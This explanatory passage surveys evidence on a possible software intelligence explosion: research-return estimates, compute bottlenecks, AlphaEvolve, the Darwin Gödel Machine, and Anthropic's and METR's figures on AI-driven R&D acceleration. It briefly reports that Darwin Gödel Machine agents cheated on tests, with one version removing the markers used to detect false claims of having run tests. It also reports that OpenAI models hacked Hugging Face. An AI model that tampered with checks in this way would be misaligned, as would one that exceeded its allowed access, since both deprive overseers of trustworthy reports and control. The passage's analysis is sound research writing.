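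Ho and Whitfill say that, taken at face value, their estimates make a software intelligence explosion seem quite plausible, but they warn that the measures of research inputs and outputs are very imperfect. The inputs are the bigger problem because AI companies seldom say how many researchers they employ. Outsiders use total headcounts instead, which include sales and office staff. This works if researchers stay a constant share of the staff, but nobody outside the companies can check whether they do.

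Headcounts also leave out the compute used for experiments. The companies were buying far more of it while they were hiring, and some of the gains in efficiency probably came from that. If we credit all the gains to the researchers, we overestimate what they could achieve on fixed hardware. In one of their calculations, Ho and Whitfill count experimental compute as a research input that makes up about two thirds of research spending and grows 3.7-fold a year. Research inputs then grow at a logarithmic rate of about 1.15 a year instead of 0.85 (doubling every year would be 0.69). Putting 1.15 into Tadepalli's estimate lowers his *r* from 1.07 to 0.8, so changing which inputs are counted is enough to move *r* across the threshold.

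### Experiments and the shortage of compute

An AI company with a million automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. How much this matters depends on whether research labour and experimental compute are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, for instance by choosing their experiments more carefully or testing ideas on small models first. They are complements if every promising idea eventually needs a large test run that more thinking can't replace.

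Economists measure how easily labour and compute can replace each other with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Above 1 the inputs are substitutes, below 1 they are complements, and at 0 they work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The table shows how much total research effort rises when labour increases and compute stays the same, if the two start out equally important.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Upper limit |
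|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | None |

The row for 0.5 has the same figures as Amdahl's law with half the work automated.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu work out what this means for an explosion on fixed hardware, assuming an AI that can fully replace human researchers. If σ is above 1, the usual condition *r* > 1 is enough. If σ is exactly 1, extra labour counts only in proportion to its share of research spending, so *r* would have to exceed 3 if chips took two thirds of the budget. If σ is below 1, research effort cannot grow past a fixed limit, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas become easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion.

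To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies responded as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company can easily replace labour with compute, it should respond by buying a lot more compute per employee. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 yearly observations in total. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from financial statements and job postings, and the price of compute from the cost of renting chips.

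When wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose by 2.58%. This is a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and compute look like good substitutes. But the companies' best models were also growing, so testing an idea on a model close to full size became more expensive. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that counts how many of these near-frontier experiments a company can afford instead of how much compute it has. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

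The same data support opposite conclusions, and the more pessimistic one depends on a very rough assumption. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The regression uses only changes over time, so a ratio that was wrong by the same factor throughout would not affect the estimates. But a constant ratio also means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, and they warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" if the actual number changed.

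Whitfill and Wu's starting figure is also in doubt. They assumed that experiments used a third as much compute as final training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI, an organisation that collects data on AI, that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Experiments would then have used nine times as much compute as final training.

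Which version is closer to the truth depends mostly on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a company can run a thousand tests with the computing power that one full-size test needs. A fixed advantage like this would raise the limit on research without removing it. But if automated researchers kept getting better at learning from small tests, the limit would keep rising.

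More price data of the same quality will probably not settle this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive, so they also propose asking research managers how much faster their teams would advance with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The managers would be guessing, but they regularly make decisions about staff and compute.

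### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

The basic growth equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than he does. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he divides AI research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

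In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the tasks AI doesn't do. With 90% of the tasks automated, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to tenfold, but that assumes the tasks cannot replace one another at all. With the moderate degree of substitution that Tadepalli assumes, the limit is about 370-fold. He took that degree of substitution from a model of the wider economy, because nobody has estimated it for AI research.

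If AI becomes more capable without becoming more efficient, it can attempt more tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them. A company with enough chips to run 1,000 automated researchers can still run only 1,000 after AI learns a new task. Running more on the same chips would require gains in efficiency.

Tadepalli calculates a return for each condition, and both must exceed 1. The efficiency return is the usual *r*, except that he focuses on the compute needed to run a model, while most other estimates use the compute needed to train one. His baseline growth rates are 0.92 a year for efficiency and 0.86 for research labour, which give a return of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At the central value, doubling cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely above the threshold of 2.

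The capability return is the number of times the ceiling set by human work doubles when cumulative research doubles. Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates the automated share in four steps:

1. He takes METR's time horizon as the length of the longest task that AI can do. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.
2. He uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how research work is divided between short and long tasks. By his estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that remained.
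3. He attributes 46% of the growth in the time horizon to better software and the rest to more training compute, which a software intelligence explosion would not have.
4. He divides the resulting rate by the growth of research labour and adjusts for how well tasks can replace one another.

The resulting capability return is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. This estimate seems comfortably above the threshold, but the second step is weak. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much of AI research lacks. The estimate of how work is divided also rests on only 15 tasks longer than four hours. When Tadepalli includes all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the time horizon automates only about 30% of the remaining work, and the capability return falls to about 1.4. If, in addition, no task could substitute for another, it would fall to about 0.5.

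To combine these uncertainties, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a range that covers the published estimates. In 49% of them, both returns exceeded 1, which produced an explosion. In 37% only efficiency fell short, in 7% only capability did, and in the other 7% both did. The 49% would change if he chose other ranges, and he stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion.

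The simulations are more useful for comparing the sources of uncertainty. Knowing the past growth of efficiency exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs exactly would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs automated researchers, not the compute for training models and running experiments. So his simulations do not include the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied, and his 49% is probably too high if that bottleneck is severe. But progress could also be faster than he assumes if AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, which he would count only as more efficient work on that task.

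### How strong the feedback is now

Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, and Whitfill and Wu all ask what would happen once AI could replace human researchers, so an *r* above 1 does not mean that AI progress is already accelerating itself. While people still do much of the work, efficiency gains add far less research labour than they would after that point. Feedback could therefore be weak today and lead to an explosion later, even if *r* stays the same.

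Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback while people are still involved. They multiply three numbers:

1. how much efficiency rises when research effort rises, which is essentially *r*;
2. how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
3. how much more capable AI becomes when efficiency rises.

If the product is above 1, progress can accelerate without more staff or hardware. The estimate uses 1 for the first number because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, and the estimate assumes that doubling efficiency does the same.

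They have almost no direct evidence for the second number, so they calculate how large it would have to be. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, and those points must double research effort to keep up the pace, which is roughly 15% more research effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

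Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with a rough estimate of the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025 that may not have helped engineers at all. If AI has since made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as the staff estimated, their productivity rose about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold increase. The researchers conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be growing stronger.

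The 9% is probably too high as a measure of the past, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and faster engineering does not speed up the parts of research limited by compute. But it may be too low as a guide to the near future, because it averages more than a year in which AI became steadily more useful. If the earlier points added little and the latest ones added a lot, the current gain per point could be well above the average.

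METR (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and says the link from AI capability to faster algorithmic progress is the most uncertain. They say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. So the calculation is some evidence that self-sustaining acceleration had not begun by mid-2026, and much weaker evidence about the following years.

Cunningham and colleagues also explain how an acceleration could start and then fade. If training a model involves two processes that each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, total efficiency can at most double, even if AI reduces that process's compute to zero. Some components may already be close to their limits. AI might also get better at problems with answers that are easy to check, such as speeding up code, without getting much better at anything else. Progress on those problems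 could accelerate with little effect on most of the economy.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, has a similar threshold at 1. He borrows the idea of a reproduction number, which in an epidemic is the number of people each patient infects. His version is

*R* = χ*a*/σ,

where *a* is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing and makes it into the next system, and σ is how quickly research gets harder (not the elasticity of substitution). When *R* is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next round.

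Burtsev does not estimate *R*, because nobody has measured its parts, and he chose the values in his scenarios for illustration. But his model shows why the speed of progress does not reliably indicate the strength of feedback. More money or staff would make progress faster without changing *R*, while an *R* just above 1 could at first look like ordinary growth. Feedback too weak to sustain itself can still speed up research. In one of his scenarios, research without feedback takes 24 years to reach a first level of capability and 96 to reach a higher one. With an *R* that always stays below 1, it takes about 21 and 74 years.

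His model also suggests that measuring one company at a time could be misleading. Suppose two companies each have an *R* of 0.8 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.3 from the other's published work or shared tools. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together each has an *R* of 1.1. Cunningham and colleagues use Anthropic's figures as their example, so their calculation could miss an acceleration that spread across the industry.

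### Why past efficiency gains matter so much

Nearly all of these calculations depend on how fast efficiency grows, and published estimates of that rate differ by more than a factor of ten. The table applies several of these estimates to both approaches. The third column divides each estimate by Tadepalli's growth rate for research labour. The last column uses each estimate to recalculate the threshold of Cunningham and colleagues, who put the actual gain at no more than about 9%.

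| What researchers measured | Efficiency gain per year | *r* | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stages of AI development, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.7 | 7% |
| All stages of AI development, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.5 | 13% |
| Compute to run a model at a fixed score on a science test | 3.2-fold | 1.4 | 14% |
| Compute for the first stage of training | 2.7-fold | 1.2 | 17% |
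| Training gains that work equally well at any scale | 1.09-fold | 0.1 | About 190% |

The highest estimate would reverse the conclusion about present feedback, because a gain of 9% per point would exceed the 7% needed. The lowest would rule out an explosion on fixed hardware. No other input in either calculation has published estimates that differ this much.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A cheaper training run does not necessarily produce a model that is cheaper to run. A company can also spend more on training to get a smaller model that costs less to run, but that saving comes from extra compute, not better ideas. Falling prices are even harder to interpret. The price of a given level of performance has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test, but this includes the effects of cheaper chips and changes in companies' pricing.

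The lowest figure comes from a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular improvements. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run contributed a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 that is independent of size. Most of the gain from better algorithms therefore depended on companies also building much larger models.

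Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of this. Let *A* be the quality of the algorithms and *T* the training compute, and suppose that capability equals *T* multiplied by whichever of *A* and *T* is smaller. If *T* is 100 and *A* is 50, capability is 5,000. Doubling *A* to 100 doubles capability to 10,000, but raising *A* further to 1,000 adds nothing unless *T* also increases. If AI progress worked like this, automated researchers on fixed hardware could make rapid gains for a while but would then have to wait for more chips.

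The same result has a more optimistic explanation. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would work well in large training runs and had little reason to look for ones that get the most out of a small run. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to look for those methods, and might find many that people had overlooked. We can't tell from the past decade how many there are, because nobody at the leading companies has had to work with a fixed stock of chips.

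### Chip factories against software

All these estimates hold hardware fixed, but AI could also speed up its own development by improving chip design or by earning money that its developers spend on hardware. Cunningham and colleagues show that these loops add to the software loop, and that progress accelerates if the combined strength of all the loops exceeds 1. They roughly estimate the software loop's strength at about 0.6. The other loops would then need to contribute more than 0.4, but nobody has yet estimated their strength.

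A feedback loop through hardware would run more slowly than one through software, however strong it was, because manufacturing takes time even if machines do all the research. When researchers find a better algorithm, their company can use it on the chips it already has, and the next model may be ready within months. New chips have to be made, and they also need buildings, cooling and electricity. Each new generation makes up only part of the hardware in use. If chips twice as powerful replace a quarter of the old ones, total computing power rises by only 25%.

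For this reason Tadepalli leaves hardware growth out of his model. He considers it unlikely to be part of the feedback over the short periods in which people fear an explosion. But the stock of AI chips is already growing quickly because investors are paying for it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that it grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate a hundredfold increase takes less than four years. In his scenarios, Burtsev uses a much lower rate of about 28% a year, at which the same increase takes about 18 years.

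The difference affects how far a software intelligence explosion could go. In Burtsev's scenarios, software can improve until running the new systems takes more compute than exists, and progress then continues only as fast as companies can build more. Local opposition can slow construction further. In the United States, at least 20 data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after protests from residents.

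## AI systems in AI research, 2025 and 2026

New data centres take years to build, but AI can already help companies get a little more computing from the ones they have. At one leading AI company, it also writes most of the code and runs many of the experiments. This is closer to the process Good described than anything in the history of chips or compilers, because the machines now do some of the thinking. We need to know how much of the thinking they do and whether this has sped up progress.

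### AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Gemini language models to improve programs. A person supplies a working program and an automatic test that scores any version of it. Gemini proposes changes, AlphaEvolve runs and scores the results, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. This is artificial evolution, as in Barricelli's experiments, except that a language model produces the mutations instead of chance.

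Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues (2025) report that AlphaEvolve, a system that runs on Gemini, found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers, which recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit in a forthcoming AI chip and made a matrix-multiplication routine 23% faster. That routine is used in training Gemini, so the system improved the training of later versions of the model it runs on.

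The faster routine cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the original had taken up about a twentieth of the total. If AlphaEvolve saved another 1% every six months, training would still take 82% as long after ten years. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say each cycle of this feedback loop takes months. People also chose the problems and wrote the tests, and the method works only where a computer can score the answer.

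The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code. Jeff Clune's group at the University of British Columbia and the Japanese company Sakana AI presented it in 2025. It is a coding agent, meaning a language model with a scaffold of tools and instructions, and it improves the scaffold in three steps:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. That agent studies its failures on programming tasks and rewrites part of its own scaffold.
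3. The new version attempts a set of tasks, and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent could fix 50% of the real software bugs in a test called SWE-bench, up from 20% at the start. On a second test that covered several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves better tools for editing files. Progress was slower when the researchers kept the agents that made the edits from improving, so some of the gains did help to produce further gains.

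But the language model inside the agent never changed, and neither did the tests or the procedure for choosing which agent to modify. Ord's warning about scaffolds applies here, since a system that can redesign only its scaffold will probably run out of improvements. The agents could also cheat on the tests. When the researchers asked the system to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have run tests, one version removed the markers the researchers used to detect such claims.

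Zhang and colleagues find the same dependence on outside tests in nearly all self-improving language-model systems. Models that criticise and revise their own answers stop improving after a few rounds, and without outside feedback their revisions often make the answers worse. Training each model on the previous model's output can cause "model collapse", in which the data lose variety from one generation to the next. Some newer systems depend less on people because their tests evolve along with the agents. Lenat had to weed out EURISKO's poor heuristics, and these systems still need a person or a test to do the same.

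### What the companies report about themselves

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later, Redwood Research examined the claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* and doubted that it was true even at Anthropic. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. According to an Anthropic stock-market filing described in Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the share was above 90% in September 2026, so Amodei's prediction came true at his own company about a year late.

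These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when it published the last of them. They also measure who wrote the code, not who decided what to build. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Anthropic also gives each new Claude model the same exercise, which is to make a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting program leaves, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up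 of real training. The gain can be much smaller when engineers have already optimised a program, as with AlphaEvolve's 1%.

In a further experiment, Anthropic gave teams of Claude agents more freedom, letting them devise their own experiments to study whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matches the performance of the weak supervisor alone, and 100% matches that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. If small-scale results often fail to carry over, researchers will still need large, expensive experiments, however cheap the small ones become.

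Anthropic has also tried to measure Claude's research judgement. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had made a poor choice, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which was told how the session had ended, judged whether the person or the model had made the better choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20%.

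In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and it collaborated on or led more than 90%. It did not reach AL5 in any area.

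Claude can "lead" a project in this sense even when a person chose the project and is supervising it. Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and had its own models do the rating, so outsiders cannot check it. Even an accurate index would not measure speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would run only 1.35 times as fast, according to the formula for partial loops.

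In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI next aims to build, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning.

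Most of these figures concern single tasks with a clear goal, and Anthropic itself finds that Claude is much better at carrying out experiments than at deciding which ones to run. In *Where's the "Intelligence Explosion"?* (2026), Naam looks for signs of acceleration in the companies' data and reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, a model can get much better at coding exercises without getting much better at the research they are supposed to represent.

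### From eight times the code to less than twice the progress

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what eight times as much code would mean for research. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and the other half on everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. In his simplest model, the value of their work is

*Y* = *C*^0.5 × *N*^0.5,

where *C* is the amount of code they produce and *N* is the amount of other work. If *C* rises eightfold and *N* stays the same, *Y* rises by √8, or about 2.8.

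He then varies how well code can substitute for other work. At one extreme, every line of code needs a fixed amount of thinking. Researchers could then at most double their code, because eliminating coding time would only double their hours for thinking. Anthropic's engineers increased their code output by far more than that, so either code can partly replace other work or much of the new code has little value. For moderate degrees of substitution, the gain stays close to 2.8.

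Kwa thinks some of the extra code may have little value. In an earlier METR trial, developers using AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for each task. If the same is true at Anthropic, half the increase could be padding, and researchers would be only about twice as productive. People also use AI to build things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of a project's tasks, and these may add little to the research. Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents make researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though he notes that others at METR disagree.

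When researchers become more productive, AI progress speeds up by a smaller factor, because experiments also need compute. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research grows as labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute stays the same, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make progress only 1.77 times as fast. To double the pace, they would have to be about 3.5 times as productive.

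| Measure | Date | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the training program in Anthropic's exercise | April 2026 | 52 |
| Code merged per engineer, compared with 2024 | April to June 2026 | 8 |
| Employees' median estimate of their own output | March 2026 | 4 |
| Researcher productivity in Kwa's simplest model | April to June 2026 | 2.8 |
| Overall pace of research in the same model | April to June 2026 | 1.8 |

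Every row describes the same company at about the same time. The first measures one task, the next three measure people, and the last measures the whole process. Treating the 52 as the speed of self-improvement would overestimate it almost thirtyfold.

The employees' estimate deserves particular caution. In METR's trial in early 2025, open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff, and the tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial shows that people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

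Rai reports that by the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. In Kwa's simplest model, that would make them 6.7 times as productive and research 2.8 times as fast. The result now depends heavily on how well code replaces other work. If it is a fairly poor substitute, the same increase would make researchers about 3.7 times as productive and double the pace of research. Code volume had risen more than fivefold in a single quarter and was becoming a less reliable measure of progress.

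### METR's measurement of the pace at Anthropic

A better method is to measure directly how quickly the models improve. Outsiders had little information about this until the autumn of 2026. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a small staff survey and did not address the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

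METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on several important points.

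METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

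The figure depends on how METR analysed the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of treating the benchmarks gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and that including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4. The choice of index also matters. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suspects that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, which depends more on advanced mathematics. Coding is probably more relevant to a feedback loop, but companies have also tried hardest to improve it and can check it most easily. METR adds that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

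METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It is much less confident in its estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Readers cannot fully examine the main evidence for AI's contribution. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

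In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its progress due to AI. This can be consistent with METR's result. If the pace rose by 90% and AI caused 80% of that rise, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. At the upper end of METR's range, the figure would be 2.6, so AI could have doubled the pace, but that is not the central estimate. Ajeya Cotra of METR nonetheless judged that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

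The result surprised some specialists, including Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed progress up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. According to thezvi, a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But the published figures do not provide a reliable trend. Anthropic estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times in its Opus 5.5 card and 1.7 times in a later card for Haiku 5.5, and METR's estimate of 1.9 followed soon afterwards. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 because it included newer, unreleased models, so the three numbers are not the same measurement repeated at three dates.

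Even so, METR's finding matters to the argument about precedents. Better computers helped engineers design better chips for half a century, yet the doubling time never shrank. At Anthropic, AI systems that help design their successors seem to have made each year's progress larger than the last. Unless METR's estimate is badly wrong, sceptics can no longer say that such feedback has never measurably accelerated progress.

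Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback was too weak to sustain itself in mid-2026, and a single doubling of the pace is compatible with that estimate. It is unclear whether the pace will keep rising. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR's understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation and that METR has no confidence in this conclusion.

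### What AI researchers expect

Researchers at the leading companies thought an acceleration was plausible well before these measurements. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first helps with coding, then takes over parts of research under human direction, and finally does whole projects. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

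The 25 participants disagreed about the obstacles. Most of those at leading AI companies saw a fairly clear path through gradual improvement, while academics more often thought progress would require fundamental breakthroughs. Eleven participants mentioned compute as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. One company researcher thought that models needed to be able to judge their own answers, and that human time would stop limiting progress once they could.

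Fifteen of the researchers distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected having good ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was validation, since a model can easily produce a thousand ideas but someone has to recognise the good ones. A doctoral student added that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while language models tend to learn what is typical. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude rarely improved on a good human choice, which is consistent with this worry, although its scores on the harder cases were rising.

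The disagreement between company and university researchers is difficult to interpret. Company researchers see new models months before anyone else, but people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join those companies, which also benefit from making large promises. Academics have no such interest, but some told Field and colleagues that their peers might think them cranks for discussing an intelligence explosion. The sample was also far from random, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. The participants' reasons are therefore more useful than the number on each side.

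Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep their most capable research models to themselves, and only a fifth expected them to release such models. The first prediction has held up well, since the models that METR found behind the recent acceleration at Anthropic were unreleased. Anyone who tracks progress only through public products may not notice a change in pace until months after it begins.

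METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every four months. Anthropic infers that if this trend holds, AI could do tasks in 2027 that would take a person weeks. The extrapolation depends on long projects differing from short ones mainly in their number of steps, but many of the researchers interviewed expected that finding good ideas would be harder to automate than carrying them out.

### What people still do

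By every available account, AI still does only part of the work of improving AI. METR found that Anthropic's researchers used AI mainly as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. People choose the problems, decide which results to trust and supervise even the work that Claude leads.

Human attention has itself become a limit on how much work AI agents get done. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Yet agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to an internal study from October described in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* If people had answered instantly, the same sessions could have contained up to five times as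 much work. The share of interactive sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% to 22% between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. In some teams, reading everything Claude produced could have taken more than half the working week, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian account of the study.

This is Amdahl's law within a single company. Writing code became much faster, so human review became the bottleneck. Anthropic has since added an automatic reviewer that checks every proposed change. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website. Machines can therefore do some of the reviewing too, but a company that lets them approve their own work loses a check on whether the improvements are real. The Darwin Gödel Machine's deleted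 markers are a small example of this risk.

Anthropic argues that progress can compound even if Claude doesn't acquire good research judgement, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If people only set directions, which is a few per cent of the work, each person can steer far more research than before. This is plausible for ordinary improvements. But by the formula for partial loops, if people keep 5% of the original work and do it no faster, research can run at most 20 times as fast. For the acceleration to continue, their share of the original work must keep shrinking.

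In its stock-market filing, Anthropic also describes its use of Claude as a feedback loop and says it believes that the computing power it devotes to this use compounds its gains. The filing shows that this loop depends heavily on outside inputs. At list prices, the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, and in April it overtook monthly spending on staff, excluding shares. Headcount had also grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024. We can't calculate the returns to research from these figures, because some of the extra AI use went to sales, law and other departments, and much of the rest may have had little value. But Anthropic's progress came with a very large increase in paid computing and a growing staff, and the definition of a runaway excludes such growth in inputs.

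People can also stop the process. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training in the summer of 2026 after its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development. These are defeaters in Chalmers's sense, so a slowdown that companies choose would not be evidence that the returns to research had fallen.
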